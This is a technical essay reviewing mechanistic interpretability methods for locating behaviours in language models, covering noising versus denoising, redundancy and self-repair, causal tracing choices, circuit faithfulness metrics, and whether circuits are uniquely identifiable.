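A researcher who noises the inputs of an OR gate one at a time will conclude that neither matters, while one who denoises them one at a time will conclude that each accounts for the whole behavior, even though neither researcher has made a measurement error. The conclusions are reversed for an AND gate. The single effects add up to 100% under both noising and denoising only for the adder.

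Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Mueller and colleagues trace the interventions that interpretability researchers use to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of causation, in which an event depends on a cause only if the event would not have happened without that cause. By that test, when both inputs of an OR gate are on, neither is a cause of the output, because the other input would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* concludes that overdetermination makes such methods miss components systematically, so the errors do not average out.

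Redundancy can also make a circuit depend on arbitrary details of the search. Most circuit-finding programs use noising. Suppose one removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. If either A or B is enough to produce the output, the program discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Faster programs that estimate effects from gradients tend to miss both connections, because a small change to either has no effect while the other is intact. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate. A circuit with ten two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest versions, all equally faithful.

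They recommend searching with both noising and denoising. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an adder. In the language models they tested, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. The method works only if the two searches are equally strict. Otherwise, some adder connections appear in only one search and are misclassified. Real components also have graded effects, so the boundary between an adder and an OR gate depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

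A more direct test is to noise both components together and subtract the sum of their individual effects from the joint effect. The difference is +1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the adder. The number of combinations makes this difficult. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but point out that redundancy is more likely within the narrow set of inputs a researcher studies. Two heads that serve different functions over the whole of the training data may still do the same thing in sentences about John giving Mary a drink.

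### Self-repair

Redundancy is harder to find when the second component contributes little until the first is removed. In the indirect-object circuit, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the gap between the logits (raw scores) of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, though they had expected the behavior to break down. They found eight other heads that strongly influenced the output after the ablation, and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had closely resembled ordinary name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favored the wrong one.

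Self-repair can occur without dropout, the training technique that Wang and colleagues suspected of causing it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, which would favor models with backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated its layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top prediction and now lowered it less.

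In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as a head's direct effect (what it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components) minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

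One mechanism they identified doesn't require any head or neuron to respond. Just before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that reflects the stream's size. Components often write in similar directions, so removing one tends to shrink the stream, and the division then magnifies everything that remains. If S′ is the scaling factor after ablation and Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect,

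Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair.

Much of the remainder may be less of a reaction than the name suggests. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components were already opposing the ablated one. Suppose a neuron adds 1.0 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron always contributes −0.6 times that amount. The intact model has a score of 0.4. Deleting the first neuron also removes the opposition, so the score falls to 0. The deleted neuron contributed 1.0 directly, but the score drops by only 0.4, which looks like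 60% self-repair. Now suppose the later neuron is instead a backup that stays at 0 and switches to 0.6 when the first neuron is deleted. The score falls from 1.0 to 0.6, again a drop of 0.4.

Weakening a signal gradually can separate the two explanations in a way that a single deletion can't, because a fixed opposition shrinks in proportion to the signal while a switch stays off until some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues therefore gradually changed the main signal in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream neurons and other directions they tested, 68 responded reliably, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. These responses were close to linear. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fit this pattern, and all seven opposed the name movers.

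This is good evidence against a switch in the cases that fit, but three of those ten heads didn't. The researchers also chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of opponents to reinforcers may not be typical. Scaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that this experiment reversed a signal, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

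A backup can be harder to find if it stays inactive while the main component works. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that measures components one at a time in the intact model. For example, a backup's activation might be 0 as long as the main component works, while an irrelevant component's activation is always 0. Ablating either one in the intact model changes nothing. They differ only after the main component is removed, when ablating the backup destroys the behavior.

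Their method therefore ablates every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows. Gong and colleagues tested it on the name movers. In their version of the task, removing the three main heads lowered the gap between the names from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Chance would give 50%, so the backups were hard but not impossible to detect in the intact model, which fits the view that at least some were already active. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method's figure fell to 40%, so the growth was specific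 to the name movers. The method requires the researcher to know the main components in advance.

Most of these measurements come from small models, and self-repair may be weaker in larger ones. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of sentence to compare six Pythia models trained on the same data. In each model, they ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name until the direct loss reached 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12.

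The difference came partly from heads that lower the score of whichever name the model is about to predict. In the smallest model, these heads subtracted about 1.1 logits before any ablation, so they had plenty of room to compensate for one by subtracting less. In the largest, they subtracted only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second family, OPT. If the trend extends to other behaviors, ablating one component at a time would be more reliable in large models than the early results suggested. However, they tested only one task, and today's leading models have far more than 12 billion parameters.

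Even with an exact account of self-repair, we must still choose what "responsible" means. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact model or the ones that compensate after it is removed. In the counterweight example, the first neuron directly adds 1.0 but the model loses only 0.4 without it, and both figures are correct.

### Patching several layers at once

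Restoring ten neighboring MLP blocks at once, as Meng and colleagues did, makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible. Suppose that only layer 17 is responsible for recalling a fact and that restoring it recovers the whole answer. All ten of the ten-layer windows that include layer 17 then show an effect of 100%, so the heat map has a bright band ten cells wide around that layer.

Suppose instead that layers 13 to 22 each contribute 10%. The window that covers exactly those layers recovers 100%, and the effect falls by 10 points with each step to either side. The brightest cell is as bright as before, so you can't tell from its brightness whether one layer or ten produced the effect. You could tell from the shape of the band, since the first case gives a flat top and the second a peak. But researchers usually average over many facts. If every fact depended on a single layer, and those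 layers were spread evenly from 13 to 22, the average would have the same peak as if every fact depended equally on all ten.

A researcher also can't recover the single-layer effects by dividing the window's effect by ten, since layers may interact. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small and subtracted the sum of the two single effects from each pair's effect. On a dataset about gender and professions, the differences ranged from about −37 to +11 on their measure. If the effects were purely additive, every difference would have been zero. They didn't test windows of ten layers, but if pairs depart this far from additivity, there is little reason to expect windows of ten to be additive. In causal tracing, single layers have weak effects and windows have strong ones, which also suggests that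 the layers partly work like an AND gate, with several needing clean activations at once.

### How far the genetic comparison goes

Nobody appears to have published work applying genetic fine-mapping to the components of a language model, so the parallel is an analogy rather than an established method. How well it holds depends on why several components look responsible.

The analogy with genetics holds closely for correlated activations. The correlation between heads A and B corresponds to linkage disequilibrium, and a successful probe on B corresponds to an inert variant's association with a disease. Geneticists handle this problem with credible sets and related methods, such as the one that *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022) applies to about 337,000 people and 19 million variants. A study based on probes alone should likewise name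 heads A and B as a pair.

Researchers can also write prompts that separate features that usually occur together, much as a study can add people from a population with different correlations. In the indirect-object circuit, certain heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, John. The signal they use could contain the name itself or the position where it first appeared. In ordinary prompts the two always change together, so adding more of those prompts could not show which one the heads use. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which only one of them changed, then patched the earlier heads that supply the signal. Altering the position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the steering heads, while altering the name and keeping the position had less than 8%. Prompts on which two heads' activations differ would separate the heads in the same way.

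The comparison is much looser for patching, because an intervention breaks correlations. When a researcher overwrites A's activation, B keeps its own value unless it depends on A. McGrath and colleagues describe causal analysis of neural networks as almost the opposite of causal analysis elsewhere. Researchers know every connection in a network, can read every variable and can intervene as often as they like, but there are a huge number of variables, and they have no obvious meaning.

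The ambiguity that remains after patching comes mostly from the model's causal structure, and larger samples don't reduce it. In fine-mapping, larger samples do reduce ambiguity unless the variants are perfectly correlated. But if heads A and B feed an OR gate, noising A alone has no effect, whether the researcher tests one prompt or ten thousand similar ones. A different intervention, such as noising both heads, reveals the redundancy. A different kind of prompt may also help if only one of the heads works on it.

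Components also cause one another's activity, but a person's genotype at one position does not change the genotype at the next, so linkage disequilibrium has no equivalent of a chain or of self-repair. The closest thing to a chain in genetics is the series of effects that follows from a variant, and fine-mapping tries to identify only the variant that starts it. For instance, the variant rs1421085 acts on body weight through two other genes, and it would make little sense to ask whether the variant or the genes are the real cause.

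For this reason, researchers can't turn patching effects into posterior inclusion probabilities (PIPs) by rescaling them to add up to 1. In the two-component chain, rescaling would give A and B 50% each. A PIP of 50% would mean the researcher doesn't know whether A is involved, but the experiment has shown that both components are. Credible sets have a similar limitation, because they represent uncertainty about which candidate is causal. If the two heads feed an OR gate, a few well-chosen interventions can show exactly how they work, and the accurate report is that either head is enough.

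## How much does the answer depend on the method?

Noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Besides the direction of patching, researchers choose how to corrupt the prompt, how to score the output, what to replace an ablated component with, how finely to divide the model, and how large an effect must be to count. Most of these choices have several reasonable options, and in one well-studied case they can change whether a behavior appears to be located in a model's late layers or its early ones.

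### Corrupting the prompt and scoring the answer

When Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise and measured the effect of restoring components by the answer's probability. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested changing each of these choices. They compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With both methods, they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in windows of five layers. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with token replacement. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

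In the original setup, restoring a window of three, five or ten neighboring layers together also raised the peak, making it 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. Their evidence comes from the indirect-object task, where the name mover heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise on the second mention of the repeated name, these heads split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that steer them then recovered only about half of the model's preference for the correct name, whereas the same restoration recovered all of it with token replacement. This makes token replacement the better default. Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, however, since token replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic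 tasks in another model, GPT-J.

The scoring method can also change which token looks most important. With noise, and scoring by probability, the effects at the last token of the subject were 1.74 times as large as those at its middle tokens. With noise, and scoring by logit difference (the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits), they were 0.77 times as large. This is probably partly because probability does not rise in proportion to logits. Suppose the right answer starts 4 logits below the only alternative, which gives it a probability of 0.02. A component that adds 2 logits raises this to 0.12, and one that adds 4 raises it to 0.50. The second component's effect is twice as large as the first's when measured by logit difference, but almost five times as large when measured by probability.

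Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that noticeably lower the correct name's score, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they used probability with token replacement. The corrupted prompt had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022.

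Even the choice of which word to corrupt changed the results. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first mention of each name found all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda recommend using token replacement and the logit difference, testing single layers before windows of layers, and trying several words to corrupt, but this advice leaves many other choices open.

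### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how researchers score a finished circuit. It lists six choices in the ablation alone and finds that seven earlier papers used seven different combinations. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads outside their indirect-object circuit with average activations, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger logit advantage over the wrong name than the full model did. Other combinations produced scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit.

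The score also depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name is higher than its logit for the wrong name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit's is higher by 2 on both. Averaging these differences first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Calculating percentages first also gave much higher scores in the indirect-object data. Some prompts there scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference, which is the denominator, was close to zero.

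To examine which method finds the true circuit, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. One of these models outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. A connection in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, so that test excludes the connection from the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, so that test includes it.

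Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the answer key for three search programs that replaced values with those from other inputs, and the programs seemed to make mistakes. When the answer key was based on the same kind of replacement and two of the programs were slightly changed, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. So even when we know exactly how a model works, we have to decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task before we can say what the circuit is. In trained models, too, zero ablation and replacement with values from other inputs can give different results for the same neurons.

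### Thousands of defensible analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured what happens when many such choices vary together. The EU's AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit is poor documentation if another competent analyst would have reported a different one.

Mahale applied one published software library to GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The study combined options for seven choices: the search method, the ablation, the corruption, the metric, the threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. After one search method crashed, 15,840 combinations, or specifications, remained. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model it mainly sits and how many components it involves. In 8,279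 cases no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 statements:

| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The two most common statements contradict each other. The most common one, at 41.1%, attributes the behavior to many components, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28.5%, attributes it to a few components, mainly in late layers. If n_c specifications give statement c and there are N in total, the chance that two different specifications disagree is

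F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

This came to 73.2%. With nine possible statements, the maximum is about 89%.

Agreeing on one choice in advance would not have helped much. When Mahale compared only specifications that shared a metric, which was the most influential choice, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. The figure was 70.1% for specifications with the same ablation and 73.1% for those with the same random seed. The seed only determines which prompts are sampled, so testing more prompts of the same kind would have made almost no difference.

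Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The table shows that distributed circuits tended to be early and sparse ones late. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, disagreement fell to an average of about 27%. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections all led to the same statement, but among circuits with 2,000 or fewer, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, depending on the size.

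The circuits are still better than random ones. Random circuits of the same size disagreed in 42% of pairs, so the search methods do find something real about the model. (Without matching for size, the random circuits looked more stable than the discovered ones, but only because large random circuits touch every component and so always give the same statement.)

One objection is that different circuits may carry out the same computation, in which case disagreement about location would matter less. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found such cases by varying the inputs while keeping the task the same. Mahale replies that the circuits in this study did not behave alike. Two circuits were typically both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected if their errors were unrelated. This reply is only partly convincing, because the least accurate circuits got about 51% of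 prompts right, roughly what guessing between two names would give, so they may not have been doing the task at all. The most accurate circuits got about 95% right and agreed on 92% of prompts, although their few errors still rarely coincided.

The threshold also removed specifications unevenly, discarding 78% of those that used a metric called sufficiency but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness. As a result, just over half of the surviving statements depend on comprehensiveness, instead of the quarter that Mahale had planned. A different threshold rule could have changed the headline figure considerably. The study also covers only one small model and one task, so its results don't justify applying the 73.2% figure to other models. Mahale had planned to repeat it on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet done so. Still, the finding that competent analysts could locate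 a behavior at opposite ends of the same network is hard to dismiss, and it is why some newer methods, such as *CIRCUS* (2026), average over the analyst's choices.

### Comparing methods, tasks and sizes of component

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used larger models and more tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They compared two fast methods that estimate patching effects without a separate run for every component:

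- EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that component. It averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.
- RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit backward from the output, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant.

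For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani kept the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared components by the number in either circuit.

Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If the circuits are equal in size, about 37% of a circuit's components also appear in the other method's circuit for the same task, and about 72% of an EAP-IG circuit's components also appear in EAP-IG's circuit for the other task.

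The high overlap between tasks in the two Gemma models comes partly from EAP-IG selecting mostly MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components (heads and MLP blocks) are MLP blocks. If the top 23 components are nearly all MLP blocks, they must include most of those 26, whatever the task. Overlap among such large components therefore doesn't show that addition and science questions use the same algorithm.

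Li and Subramani then tested how the size of the components affects the result. They measured consistency as the share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the damage done by ablating a task's own circuit minus the average damage done by ablating other tasks' circuits.

| Method and components | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
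| EAP-IG, heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| RelP, heads and MLP blocks | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| EAP-IG, neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| RelP, neurons | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recurred from example to example, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to a task, but few neurons recurred across examples. Sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from activations, behaved much like neurons in a preliminary test on one model.

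There were exceptions. Ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task left accuracy on that task unchanged. For addition, Li and Subramani removed only the heads and MLP blocks that belonged to its circuit and not to another task's. This eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks, so at least one task did have specialized components at this scale.

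A lack of specificity may also reflect how the model actually works. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks may do general work that every task requires, such as turning tokens into useful representations. If so, addition does depend on them, but calling them the addition circuit would be misleading because the other five tasks depend on them too.

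### Heads that patching misses

Two methods can agree closely when they estimate the same quantity. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared full activation patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B with a fast gradient-based approximation. The two methods' lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, and their lists of the top 150 by 91%. Their rankings of all the heads agreed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

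The agreement disappears when researchers look for heads that encode an idea instead of heads that restore an answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, gave two Llama 3.1 models examples of a relation, such as pairs of antonyms, followed by a word to complete. The examples could be in English, in another language or in multiple-choice form. They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. Many of these heads scored low on patching. Patching with antonym prompts in all three formats didn't help, since 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same. In some cases, the heads that encoded the relation did so correctly even though the model gave the wrong answer.

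A follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), extended the comparison to seven relations and four models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads by patching and the top 20 by encoding shared no heads, and the two top-100 lists shared six. The lists overlapped more in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 7B the top-100 lists shared 39 heads.

These heads might carry information that nothing else in the model uses, like head B in the earlier example about plural subjects. To find out, Opiełka and colleagues steered the model with the heads' combined output. They wrote prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations, so that the model favored the French word for "salty" and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. Adding the combined output for antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points. Without any examples in the prompt, the same kind of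 intervention had little effect. The heads seem able to strengthen a relation that is already present but not to introduce one. Patching tests whether they can introduce one, because the corrupted prompt contains no consistent relation.

This doesn't prove that the model normally relies on these heads. The researchers chose the strength of the added signal based on its effect, and in the 2025 study a tenfold amplification worked best. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the heads detect a relation for other heads to act on or belong to a separate backup circuit. Patching correctly measured each head's effect on the output, but a researcher who used it to find where the model represents antonyms would have looked in the wrong heads.

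### What a benchmark can settle

If different choices lead to different circuits, one remedy is for everyone to make the same choices. *MIB* fixes the tasks, the corrupted prompts, the ablation and the metric, so that researchers can compare methods fairly. It calculates faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. One of its two scores, the circuit-model distance, measures how far f is from 1 across circuits of many sizes. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

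The benchmark can separate good methods from poor ones. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a fast method that scores connections got 0.03, while a similar method that scores whole components got 0.38. But the benchmark often can't separate good methods from each other. In Llama-3.1 8B, three methods all scored 0.01 on the same task. Methods that tie may still have found different circuits, because the score measures how a circuit behaves, not which components it contains.

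*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Entrants improved their results by averaging several methods' scores, or by dropping connections whose effect switched between positive and negative from sample to sample. Even with everything else fixed, the best method depended on the goal. Averaging worked best for finding components that help performance, while dropping inconsistent connections worked best for matching the full model.

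Fixing the choices also favors methods that make the same ones. *MIB* ablates components by replacing their values with those from a contrasting prompt, and methods that use such replacements when searching for components do better than those that use averages. For one method on GPT-2 small, the score was 0.03 with values from a contrasting prompt and 0.29 with averages, where lower is better.

To test whether a high-scoring method finds the right components, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. The benchmark includes one, which its creators trained to perform the indirect-object task. On this model, the advantage disappeared. The version of the method that used averages ranked a true connection above a false one 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the version that used contrasting prompts. Exact patching of each connection had the best distance score on GPT-2 small,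 at 0.02, but on the known circuit it ranked true connections above false ones only 28% of the time, worse than random scoring. The benchmark's creators ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the failure. They also cite the weakness of testing connections one at a time. Researchers can't run this test on GPT-2 small or any other model that wasn't built around a known circuit.

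## Is there one right location to find?

Checking a search method against a known circuit assumes that the model has one correct circuit, and many researchers write as though every model does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) collected phrases such as "discover the circuit" from well-known papers and found no paper that stated uniqueness as an assumption. But if several circuits pass all of the field's tests, a better search method won't narrow them down to one.

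### Not knowing the location and not having one

Two researchers who attribute the same behavior to different attention heads may have tested too few prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this estimation error, and larger samples reduce it. The paper treats non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, as the deeper problem because more evidence of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

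The term comes from statistics. If a model with parameters θ predicts a distribution of data P_θ, its parameters are identifiable when

P_θ = P_θ′ only if θ = θ′

In the model y = (a + b)x, the values a = 1 and b = 3 predict the same data as a = 2 and b = 2. The data can show that the sum is 4, but they can't determine a and b separately, however large the sample.

Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies a fixed set of criteria. They count two explanations as conflicting only if both explain the same behavior with the same kind of simplification but differ in the algorithm or in its location in the network. An explanation in terms of layers and another in terms of neurons may therefore both be right.

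Under this definition, a behavior can have a single true location that the evidence doesn't identify, just as association data can't show which of two perfectly correlated variants affects a disease. A behavior can also have no single location, as when two attention heads feed an OR gate, and knowing every weight in the model wouldn't change that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a related distinction between underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. It mainly affects methods that only observe the model, such as probes, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer or simpler explanations. Overdetermination, as in the OR gate, mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and reducing it requires more targeted interventions.

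### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible circuit in a language model, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search completely. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

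They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might implement them. To test a mapping between an algorithm and the network, they set an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would be for a different input, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 mappings for which the outputs always agreed, including at least one for each algorithm.

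These totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, and the first two differ only in the gate assigned to the output neuron. One gate outputs 1 whenever its first input is 0, while the other also requires its second input to be 1. Their outputs differ only when both inputs are 0, which never happens in this network. Other interpretations in the list differ more, for instance by swapping the roles of the two neurons in the first hidden layer.

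The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The true circuit counts are higher, because the circuit search covered only the sparser circuits. Among the networks with at least one explanation, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

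Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change beyond that. A network learning more tasks probably has less spare capacity for computing each one in several ways. Language models are very large but also learn a wide variety of tasks, so it is hard to predict from these experiments how many explanations a typical behavior has.

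XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass because it has only four possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and searched its last few layers. They found 3,209 circuits that worked, so any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue in at least 3,209 ways. However, the layers they searched had only three neurons each.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

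In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in the language model GPT-2 that perform the same task, completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Their program learns which connections to keep so that the model still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the program again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

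This produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, about 4% of the connections found in either circuit. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 runs, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

It is less clear that the intact model uses both circuits. If they worked independently, removing one would leave the other to complete the task. But when Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are vital, or the rest of the model interferes with the remaining circuit. A program that chooses freely among more than 30,000 connections might also assemble a working circuit that the model doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*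 lists circuit discovery among the methods that can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. By itself, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. As with an OR gate, testing one connection at a time would miss all three.

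### Different connections, same computation

Circuits can also differ because the researcher used different prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten more random words. It then reads the first five again and has to predict the target. The task was the same in all five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control mixture of all four. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75 circuits.

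In all five models, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Someone who compared only the lists of connections might conclude that the model has specialized circuits for rare and common words.

The researchers then tested what the band-specific connections did. They took the core of connections found in all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and ran the result on every band. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the additions helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

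The connections found in all five conditions were not enough by themselves, retaining only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. But the larger set of connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in each of the four models above 70 million parameters. The researchers also copied activations at the final position from prompts in one band to prompts in another. In those four models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

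A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two distinct routes to an answer. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The same circuit-finding procedure then found circuits that overlapped by 79% within a route but 21% between routes, and connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the tests can detect separate mechanisms, though two routes in an ordinary language model might be harder to tell apart.

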